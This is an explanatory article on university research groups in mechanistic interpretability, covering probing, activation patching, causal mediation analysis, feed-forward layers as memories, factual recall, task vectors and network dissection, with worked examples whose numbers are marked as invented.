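# University research groups in mechanistic interpretability

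## What the university groups took up, and what they were doing before

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations of its internal parts. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network gives good outputs, but it leaves no record of what the weights do. Researchers study the weights, and the intermediate numbers the network computes with them, to work out how it arrives at an answer.

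The name "mechanistic interpretability" comes from a team at OpenAI that studied image models around 2020, and AI companies, especially Anthropic, have produced much of the best-known work since. Many university groups took up the subject from about 2022, coming from natural language processing (NLP, the study of computer systems that handle human language), causal inference, cognitive science, neuroscience, computer vision and physics. Some of them had by then spent six years looking inside language models without using the word "mechanistic", which is one reason researchers still argue about the field's history.

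### How a transformer processes text

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a teaching tool built at Northeastern University, reports that one of Meta's Llama models splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A transformer then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises.

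The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Most later work has adopted the account of it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), published by Anthropic. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it without replacing it, so at any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can write in different directions without interfering with each other.

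Two types of component do the writing. An attention head copies information from one position to another. For each position it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones (never the later ones), mixes what it reads there according to those weights, and adds the result to the current position:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head reads and how it writes. The formula separates $A$ (where to read) from the product $W_O W_V$ (what to move), so a researcher can study each on its own. The other type of component is the feed-forward layer, or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position independently.

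After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. To produce a second token, the program appends the first to the text and runs the model again.

### Features, circuits and probes

A network's activations at some internal point are the numbers it computes there while processing one input. Much of the vocabulary for describing them goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI essay about the image model InceptionV1. *Zoom In* uses "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle. It treats features as directions in activation space, meaning weighted combinations of neurons.

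Sometimes a neuron responds to a single feature, but often it responds to several. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Olah and colleagues suspected that the network shares neurons between features to save space, an idea now known as superposition. Researchers later tried to separate the features with sparse autoencoders.

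A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out one task. In InceptionV1, a car detector takes input from a window detector for the upper part of its receptive field and a wheel detector for the lower part. The weights between the neurons show this directly. In language models, the parts of a circuit are usually attention heads and feed-forward layers.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, describe a typical case from 2016. The researchers ran two trained translation models on sentences with grammatical annotations, recorded the activations, and trained a simple classifier to predict the annotations from the activations. The classifier succeeded, and lower layers held more local information than upper ones.

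A classifier's success shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that it affects the output. Belinkov and Glass cite a study in which a classifier recovered tense from a translation model's activations about 90% of the time, while the translations had the right tense only 79% of the time. The classifier may also learn the task itself. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) describes a study from the first workshop on the subject in which probes also scored quite well on networks with random weights. By 2021 there was enough criticism for *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) to review it as a literature of its own.

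The logit lens is a related reading method that needs no training. It applies the unembedding to the residual stream at a middle layer, as if that layer were the last, and it too shows only what can be read from the vector. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 vector at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower gives "France" first and "Paris" third.

### One patching experiment, step by step

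Researchers intervene on a model to find out what affects its output. In activation patching, they replace an activation from one run with the activation from another run and see how the output changes. The procedure below follows *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), but the numbers are invented.

Take two prompts that differ in one respect: "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" (the source) and "The Colosseum is in the city of" (the destination). Run a 40-layer model on the source and save all its activations. Suppose it scores "Paris" at 9 and "Rome" at 4, a difference of +5. On the destination prompt it scores "Paris" at 3 and "Rome" at 8, a difference of −5. Now run the destination prompt again, but at one layer and one position overwrite the residual stream with the saved source vector, and let the rest of the computation proceed from there. Repeat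 for other places:

| Place of the patch (invented numbers) | Paris | Rome | Difference | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 3.0 | 8.0 | −5.0 | 0% |
| End of the landmark's name, layer 10 | 8.0 | 5.0 | +3.0 | 80% |
| Final "of", layer 10 | 3.2 | 7.9 | −4.7 | 3% |
| End of the landmark's name, layer 30 | 3.1 | 7.9 | −4.8 | 2% |
| Final "of", layer 30 | 8.5 | 4.5 | +4.0 | 90% |

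At layer 10, the information that distinguishes the two landmarks is at the landmark's name, and by layer 30 it is at the last word, where the model makes its prediction. Only attention heads move information between positions, so the next step would be to patch individual heads in the layers between.

The result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. Both are in English and ask for a city, so this experiment can't locate whatever handles the language or the type of question. A source prompt in Italian would help with the language, and one ending in "the country of" would help with the type of question.

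Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether they are sufficient to produce it, while copying the other way tests whether they are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can disagree. If a late component depends on two inputs, A and B, restoring A alone achieves nothing, but damaging A alone breaks the behaviour. If either input is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but damaging A alone doesn't break it. This happens in real models, where "backup" heads take over when a researcher disables the main ones.

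The technique is also called causal tracing, resample ablation, interchange intervention (the term in work on causal abstraction) and causal mediation analysis (the statistical method behind it). Several groups came to it in different ways.

### What language researchers were doing from 2016

People have looked inside networks that process language for as long as such networks have existed. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained one on the English past tense and built a version with eight inputs and eight outputs so that they could describe it completely. Around 1990 Jeffrey Elman showed that networks trained to predict the next word sorted words into grammatical classes without being taught those classes.

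The modern work began when neural networks replaced older language systems, whose designers had chosen inputs such as parts of speech and syntactic categories by hand. In much of the research that Belinkov and Glass surveyed, researchers tested whether those linguistic concepts had reappeared inside the new networks. The results were mostly positive for common patterns and less clear for rare ones.

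By 2018 there was a community with its own workshop, BlackboxNLP. The first edition drew 75 submissions, and more than 600 people signed up. The organisers, Alishahi and colleagues, named psychology, linguistics and neuroscience among its inspirations. The best paper award went to a study that was already changing a model's internal states as well as reading them. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe to predict from a language model's internal states whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. When the probe was wrong, they nudged the states towards the right answer, and the model got better at verb agreement. Belinkov and Glass singled out the study in the same year, complaining that most other work measured correlation and suggesting that methods from causal inference might help.

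### The name, and the move from images to language

Chris Olah, who led the OpenAI work on image models, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces its first public use to the essay series that began with *Zoom In* in March 2020. Olah wanted to distinguish the work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a decision and were then the dominant method for image models. In his 2020 slide deck *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, he describes the aim as reverse engineering the network by first understanding every neuron, then the weights that connect them. He notes on another slide that this "generally isn't what interpretability research aims to do".

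Several of the researchers moved to Anthropic and in December 2021 turned to language models. Elhage and colleagues started with transformers that had at most two layers and no feed-forward layers. In the two-layer models they found what they called induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, these heads raise B's score as the next token.

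The mechanism takes two heads. A head in the first layer copies some information about each token to the next position, so the position that holds B is also marked "preceded by A". At the second A, a head in the next layer gives high weight to positions with that mark and copies B. A one-layer model can't do this. The pair works even on repeated strings of random tokens, so it can't be relying on memorised phrases.

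Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then went much further in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposing that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of every size. In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text to go on. Across 34 models, the heads formed during the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning jumped. Changes to the architecture that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when in-context learning jumped. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The researchers acknowledged that the evidence for large models was correlational.

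Later tests support the mechanism better than the broader claim. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance accuracy on artificial sequences, while disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. But in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested 12 models on tasks taught through ten examples in the prompt. Performance depended mainly on different heads, which carry a compact code for the task called a "function vector".

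Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters hurt performance about as much as removing random heads, as long as they kept the heads that were also function-vector heads. Much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues' results comes from the choice of measure. Olsson and colleagues compared prediction error at the 500th token with error at the 50th. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. They also found that some function-vector heads start out in training as induction heads, but never the reverse.

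### Two communities and four meanings

By 2022, then, two sets of people were studying the insides of language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that "mechanistic" came to have four meanings as a result:

- In the narrow technical sense, the research finds causal mechanisms, inside the network, that lead from input to output. Probing alone doesn't count, and neither do tests of behaviour.
- In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals.
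- In the narrow cultural sense, it is whatever comes from the community that grew up around Olah's programme and AI safety.
- In the broad cultural sense, it is all interpretability research, at least on language models.

Some would make the first sense even stricter by requiring a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude induction heads. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed a definition that also requires explanations to be falsifiable. The broad senses, however, have become the most common.

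The third sense is awkward because it classifies papers by who wrote them. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain it by where researchers published and talked. Many in the newer community came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning, because they thought advanced AI might be catastrophic and hoped that understanding it would help. Until mid-2023 they mostly published on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and talked on Discord and Slack. Language researchers published at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and many on each side didn't see the other's work.

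Complaints began when the newer community started submitting papers to academic conferences. Belinkov wrote that one prominent paper ignored about five years of relevant research. Jacob Andreas of MIT said of another that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, though two academic teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

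This history comes from two researchers on the language side who were publishing on interpretability before 2020, and the other side would tell it differently. Elhage and colleagues wrote that no project comparable to the one on image models yet existed for language models. That was wrong if it meant studying internals, or even intervening on them, but it is much easier to defend if it meant recovering a whole algorithm from the weights. A probe can establish that a layer contains information about whether the subject is singular or plural, whereas the account of induction heads explains which part writes what, which part reads it, and why one layer isn't enough.

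Saphra and Wiegreffe concede that this went beyond earlier work, which had described attention heads one at a time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Olah with one of the first truly systematic attempts to understand all of a network's pieces, but admits that his years at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colour his view.

Since 2023 the two communities have partly merged. BlackboxNLP held a panel on the divide that year, and workshops on mechanistic interpretability began to invite established language researchers. The course pages of the Bau Lab at Northeastern list Anthropic's 2021 framework alongside an academic primer on transformers. Not all of the motives were scientific, and Saphra and Wiegreffe openly acknowledge that the label attracted students and grants. Attendance remained lopsided. In slides for a talk, Saphra and Wiegreffe note that members of the newer community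 rarely came to ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite invitations.

The main university groups came to these shared methods with different questions. The table is simplified, since people have moved between groups and most groups now work on several of these questions.

| Group | Home discipline | Lead researchers | Early question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technion and Tel Aviv | NLP | Yonatan Belinkov, Mor Geva | What does a language model know, and which parts hold it? |
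| Northeastern | Computer vision | David Bau | Where does a computation happen, and can one change it there? |
| Stanford | Linguistics, philosophy, causal inference | Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard, Atticus Geiger | Does the network implement a given causal model? |
| MIT | Physics; NLP | Max Tegmark; Jacob Andreas | Do simple laws describe what networks learn? Do language models track what a text is about? |
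| Harvard | Data visualisation, neuroscience | Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas | Does a network build a model of the world behind its data, and can people see it? |
| Brown | NLP and cognitive science | Ellie Pavlick | Do language models have concepts and rules like those that cognitive scientists attribute to people? |
| Continental Europe | Linguistics, machine learning | Willem Zuidema (Amsterdam), Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała (Tilburg), among others | Do a network's internal states reflect the structure of language? |

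## Technion and Tel Aviv: what language models know and where they keep it

Yonatan Belinkov's group at the Technion in Haifa and Mor Geva's at Tel Aviv University both come from natural language processing (NLP). They study model internals through questions that language researchers had long asked, such as which words are nouns, what a name refers to, and what usually follows a phrase. They also kept NLP's habit of judging a score against what a trivial system would get on the same data, and much of their work consists of finding a suitable system for that comparison.

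### What translation models learn about words

Belinkov began by studying machine translation and speech recognition during a doctorate at MIT. For *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017), Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues trained translation systems on TED talks. They then probed the encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, for each word's part of speech or full grammatical form. The systems were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer.

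The researchers changed one thing at a time and compared the probe's results. Systems that built word vectors from letters did much better than systems that gave every word its own vector. For Arabic, part-of-speech accuracy was 14.3 points higher overall and 37.6 points higher on words not in the training data. This makes sense, since Arabic writes "the" as a prefix and marks many plurals with suffixes.

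The encoder's Arabic vectors held the most information about Arabic grammar when the system translated into English, less when it translated into German, and the least when it translated into Hebrew, even though Hebrew's grammar is the closest to Arabic. This may be because the English system was the best translator of the three. To investigate, Belinkov and colleagues trained a network to reproduce its Arabic input. It did so almost perfectly, but its vectors were worse for predicting grammar. The researchers concluded that a better translation model learns more informative vectors, but only if it has to translate rather than copy.

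### Why probing lost trust

All of these comparisons rely on the probe's accuracy, but the probe may have learned the task from its own training labels. For example, it may use the vectors only to identify the word "dog", and have learned from the labels that "dog" is a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how far this happens. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word occurred. Nothing about English grammar predicts these labels, so a probe can only memorise them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. These are their results on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model:

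| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task and learns meaningless labels almost as well. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may just make the word easier to recognise. The 2017 translation study had used a probe with a hidden layer, although a linear one showed similar trends.

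Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that random labels make an odd control. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it has the same label everywhere, so the best possible model just memorises each word's label. They preferred to compare the vectors with a deliberately degraded version of them. According to Belinkov, later work found the two criteria almost equivalent, both in theory and in practice. The deeper disagreement is about which probe to use. Pimentel and colleagues wanted the most powerful probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the vectors contain. That seems right for testing whether the information is there at all, but a simple probe is better for testing whether the rest of the network could easily read it.

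A probe's selectivity doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still recover the property from the models' vectors.

These lessons haven't spread everywhere. Much recent safety work looks for a single direction in activation space that represents, for example, refusing a request. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) says this subfield lacks the discipline of the probing literature, and runs two controls, one with random labels and one with random directions.

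### Amnesic probing: take the information out

A more direct way to find out whether a model uses some information is to remove it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues at Bar-Ilan University, near Tel Aviv, did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and then used projection to remove the directions the probe had used from the model's vectors. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe was more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Then they had the model predict words from the altered vectors.

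The researchers tested BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in hidden words. BERT identified about 94% of the words when they were left visible and its vectors were intact. Any damage to the vectors might lower that accuracy, so as a control they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
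|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found no significant correlation between how accurately a probe could detect a property and how much removing it hurt the model. For example, a probe could detect the starts of phrases quite well (guessing gives 59% accuracy), but removing that information from the last layer did no harm.

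The method is imprecise for properties with many classes. Removing the 45-class version of part of speech took out 585 of 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy by 38 points. As another control, the researchers gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its final layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information. When the researchers hid the words, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 4.7% whether they removed grammatical relations or random directions, so we can't conclude anything about grammatical relations from that test.

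Amnesic probing also inherits a weakness of probes, since it removes only what a linear probe can find. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues against relying on probes to remove concepts or detect them. Belinkov contrasted the Bar-Ilan result with the 2018 experiment in which adjusting a model's states with a probe had improved its verb agreement. Probes only sometimes find information that a model uses, so each case has to be tested with its own intervention.

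### Causal mediation analysis

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied a method from medical statistics to language models. A drug may give patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. Causal mediation analysis separates the part of the drug's effect that passes through the aspirin, called the mediator, from the rest. In the paper, the mediator is a neuron or an attention head. Belinkov was one of three joint first authors in a largely Harvard team.

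Their case was gender bias. Given the prompt $u$ = "The nurse said that", a model may continue with "he" or "she". Let $y$ be the probability of the continuation that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it, here $p(\text{he})/p(\text{she})$. The intervention changes "nurse" to "man". Write $y_{\text{null}}$ for the ratio without the change and $y_{\text{set}}$ for the ratio with it, and let $z$ be the activation of the mediator. Averaged over prompts, the effects are:

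$$\text{Total} = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{set}}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right]$$

$$\text{Direct} = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{set},\,z_{\text{null}}(u)}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right]$$

$$\text{Indirect} = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{null},\,z_{\text{set}}(u)}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right]$$

To measure the direct effect, one changes "nurse" to "man" in the text but holds the mediator at the value it had with "nurse". To measure the indirect effect, one keeps "nurse" in the text and sets the mediator to the value it would have had with "man". Measuring the indirect effect is therefore activation patching, with "man" as the source and "nurse" as the destination.

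The first two rows of the table below are Vig and colleagues' measurements. The last two are invented values for a mediator made up of a few neurons.

| Text | Mediator's value comes from | he | she | $y$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | nurse | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 | (baseline) |
| man | man | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 | Total: 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6 |
| man | nurse | 28% | 2.8% | 10.0 | Direct: 10.0/0.14 − 1 ≈ 70.4 |
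| nurse | man | 8% | 16% | 0.5 | Indirect: 0.5/0.14 − 1 ≈ 2.6 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to 73, well short of the total effect of 92.6. In a linear model they would equal the total, but in a neural network the mediator's influence can depend on the activity of the rest of the network. Here the neurons have a larger effect when the rest of the model is also processing "man".

Models are easier to study than patients in one respect, because researchers can run the same model both with and without an intervention. Medical researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug, so they need assumptions to estimate its effect.

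Vig and colleagues ran the analysis on five sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In the small version, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six chosen were in two middle layers. Changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing all of them. The heads acted mostly independently, so their separate effects added up to roughly their joint effect. The neurons' separate indirect effects summed to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 when all were changed at once, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed most of their joint effect.

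The pattern was less clear in models like BERT. It is also debatable how much of this is bias. After "The man said that", "he" is the natural continuation, so the experiment finds components that carry gender information in general, including legitimate information. The method has remained in use since the case study. Belinkov soon worked with David Bau's group, now at Northeastern, on ROME, which uses a similar intervention to locate facts before editing them.

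### Feed-forward layers as memories

Geva's work started from a different gap. Around 2020 most research on transformers concerned attention, though feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, rewrote such a layer as a sum over its neurons (leaving out constant terms):

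$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, which the layer compares with the incoming vector $x$, and a value $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to the match. The layer first applies a function $f$ to the match, which typically sets negative matches to zero. Other researchers had already noticed that this resembles a memory, and Geva and colleagues wanted to find out what this memory stored.

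They took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, ten per layer. For each key, they searched all the training sentences for the 25 openings that matched it most strongly. Graduate students in NLP looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the openings. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television programmes. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched surface features such as the last word, while those in the higher layers mostly matched topics.

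The researchers applied the unembedding to each value $v_i$, as the logit lens does to the residual stream, and checked whether the top-ranked word was the one that followed the key's best-matching text. The words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but thousands of times better than chance (0.0004%).

The model uses many entries at once, though the word "memory" may suggest that it looks up one at a time. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single value in it. The annotation had weaknesses because one person judged each key and the study had no set of random keys for comparison.

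The follow-up added that comparison. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, treated each neuron's contribution as an update to the scores of all words. If $e_w$ is the unembedding vector of word $w$ and $m_i$ is the strength of the match, then adding $m_i v_i$ changes the word's probability as follows:

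$$p(w) \propto \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(e_w \cdot m_i v_i)$$

The neuron thus multiplies each word's weight by a factor specific to that word. If $e_w \cdot m_i v_i$ is 0.7, the word's weight roughly doubles. Annotators read the 30 words that each value raised most and looked for themes shared by at least four of them. One value in GPT-2 raised "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", along with "burgers" and "sushi". In the Wikipedia model, 55% of the top words belonged to a theme, compared with 23% for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%.

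The signal is real, but nearly two thirds of GPT-2's top words fitted no theme. Geva and colleagues think the annotators missed some themes because the task was hard and took 8.5 minutes per vector. They also found that the layers build predictions mostly by raising the score of the word the model finally predicts, and much less by lowering the scores of other candidates. Strengthening ten hand-picked contributions cut toxic output from GPT-2 by almost half. Interest in these neurons revived when sparse autoencoders became popular. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the original neurons come close in interpretability to the features that sparse autoencoders learn with much more compute.

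### How a model recalls a fact

If feed-forward layers store facts, the model still needs a way to retrieve the right one. Geva, by then at Google DeepMind, studied this with colleagues there and Amir Globerson of Tel Aviv University in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). They used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". For both a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, they used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly.

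Their main tool was attention knockout, which stops the last position from reading certain earlier positions over a window of several layers. They measured how far this lowered the probability of the right answer. Blocking the words of the relation ("is owned by") had the largest effect in earlier layers, where it reduced the probability by 35–45%. Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") reduced it by up to 60% in later layers. Further experiments on what happens in between led them to a three-step account.

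1. **The model enriches the subject.** Over the early and middle layers, the vector at the subject's last token comes to hold many associated words. For "Iron Man" these include "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". Close to half of the vector's top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten early feed-forward layers reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.
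2. **The relation moves to the last position.** Attention copies information about "is owned by" there, before most of the information about the subject arrives.
3. **Attention extracts the answer.** Heads in the upper layers read the enriched subject and write the requested attribute to the last position. For 68.2% of prompts, some attention layer's output had the final answer as its top word. The answer ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the subject's own vector, so the heads were selecting it and not just passing on the leading word.

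The third step was surprising because many researchers had assumed that only feed-forward layers stored facts. In about 30% of the extractions in GPT-2, the weights of an attention head directly showed the link between subject and answer.

The account has gaps. In nearly a third of prompts, no attention layer produced the answer as its top word. Enrichment also seems to add loose associations, not only facts. For example, the vector for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, gave "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Geva and colleagues point out that reading a vector through the vocabulary is only an approximation, especially in early layers, and that during a knockout information may still pass through layers they didn't block. Models also differ in how they recall facts. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early feed-forward layers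 play the key role in GPT-type models, but attention plays a larger role in Alibaba's Qwen models.

### Task vectors

Besides recalling stored facts, a model can learn a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", it will answer "Yellow". In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) asked whether the model first condenses the examples into a rule and then applies it.

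They ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and saved the vector at the last arrow in a middle layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and put the saved vector in the same place. Because the vector came from the dummy query, it couldn't contain anything about corn. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of the full prompt, against 10–20% for the query without the vector.

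They also tested vectors that conflicted with the examples in the prompt. When the examples changed verbs to the past tense and they inserted the vector for "-ing" forms, the model produced "-ing" forms 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the model performed the inserted vector's task 77–78% of the time. When they projected the vectors onto the vocabulary, the top ten words for the French-to-English translation vector included "English", though the word appeared nowhere in the prompt.

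This is good evidence that a single vector can represent a simple task. Hendel and colleagues tested only single-token answers, and they say they don't explain how the model forms or uses the vector. Two years later, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still called the mechanism poorly understood and conjectured that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples. Researchers at Northeastern independently found the closely related function vectors, as *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) notes.

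### Circuits that depend on position, and edits in the vocabulary

The Technion group has since moved from single components to whole circuits, including studies of how models do arithmetic. Automatic methods for finding circuits usually give each component or connection one score for the whole prompt, but a component may matter at one word and not at the next, as the Eiffel Tower example showed. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration with Northeastern, scores each connection separately at each position. Its method starts from edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection without running every patch.

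Prompts differ in length, so "position 5" may be part of a name in one and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues therefore use a schema that marks spans with the same role, such as the subject, however many tokens they contain. Their circuits offer a better trade-off between size and faithfulness than earlier ones, but they depend on how well the schema divides up the prompt.

Another Technion method, REVS (2025), applies the vocabulary reading to privacy. To make a model forget sensitive information, such as a memorised email address, REVS edits the model so that the relevant tokens rank lower in the vocabulary. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), whose last author is Geva, cites REVS and calls for research that people can act on.

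### What this tradition counts as a good explanation

Researchers in this line of work want an explanation to hold over a whole dataset, to use terms that other people can check, and to do better than a mundane alternative. The last requirement is probably their most distinctive contribution. Anyone who searches a large network for long enough will find a neuron that looks meaningful, and one striking example doesn't show how often the same search would have succeeded on noise. Belinkov therefore advises researchers to report upper and lower bounds and suitable controls, and to intervene on the model before claiming that it uses what they found, though he doesn't ask for all of this in every study.

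The same review notes that researchers must decide in advance which property to probe for, and that the choice often depends on which annotations already exist, usually in English. A model may organise language in ways that no linguist has named, and probes for known categories, such as nouns, won't find them. Reading vectors through the vocabulary doesn't require annotations, but it can show only what single tokens can express.

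Belinkov also found few cases, as of 2021, in which probing had helped anyone build a better model. In one, engineers redesigned a question-answering system so that its lower layers processed the question and the passage separately, because researchers had found through probing that lower layers handle local information.

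## Northeastern: locate a computation, then change it

David Bau's lab at Northeastern University in Boston works from the view that you understand a part of a network when you can change it and correctly predict which of the model's outputs will change and which will stay the same. Changing an answer isn't enough, because further training can do that without any understanding of how the model works. But if certain weights hold the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then editing them to give the tower a new location should change every output that depends on where the tower is, without changing where the model places the Louvre.

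Bau worked as a software engineer for about two decades, at companies including Microsoft and later Google, before starting a doctorate at MIT in 2015 with the computer vision researcher Antonio Torralba. After a one-year postdoc with Martin Wattenberg at Harvard, Bau opened the Northeastern lab in 2022.

### Network dissection

By 2017 researchers had noticed single neurons in image networks that seemed to detect table lamps or bicycle wheels, but a person had to look at the pictures and judge what each neuron detected. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this judgement with a measurement in *Network Dissection*. They studied convolutional networks, in which each neuron (or "unit") applies one pattern detector at every place in the image, producing a map of activations. The procedure has three steps.

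1. **Collect labelled image regions.** The researchers merged several datasets into one called Broden, which covers more than a thousand concepts: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For most of them, annotators had marked the exact pixels that show the concept.
2. **Set an activation threshold.** For each unit, they found the level that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. The unit counts as "on" wherever it exceeds this level.
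3. **Score the overlap.** They compared the region where the unit is on with the labelled region for each concept.

The score is the area that the two regions share divided by the area that they cover together, summed over the dataset:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the region of image $x$ where unit $k$ is on, and $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$. Suppose a unit is on in 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and the two regions share 500 pixels. The score is then 500/2,000, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is low, but adjusting it didn't change the networks' ranking.

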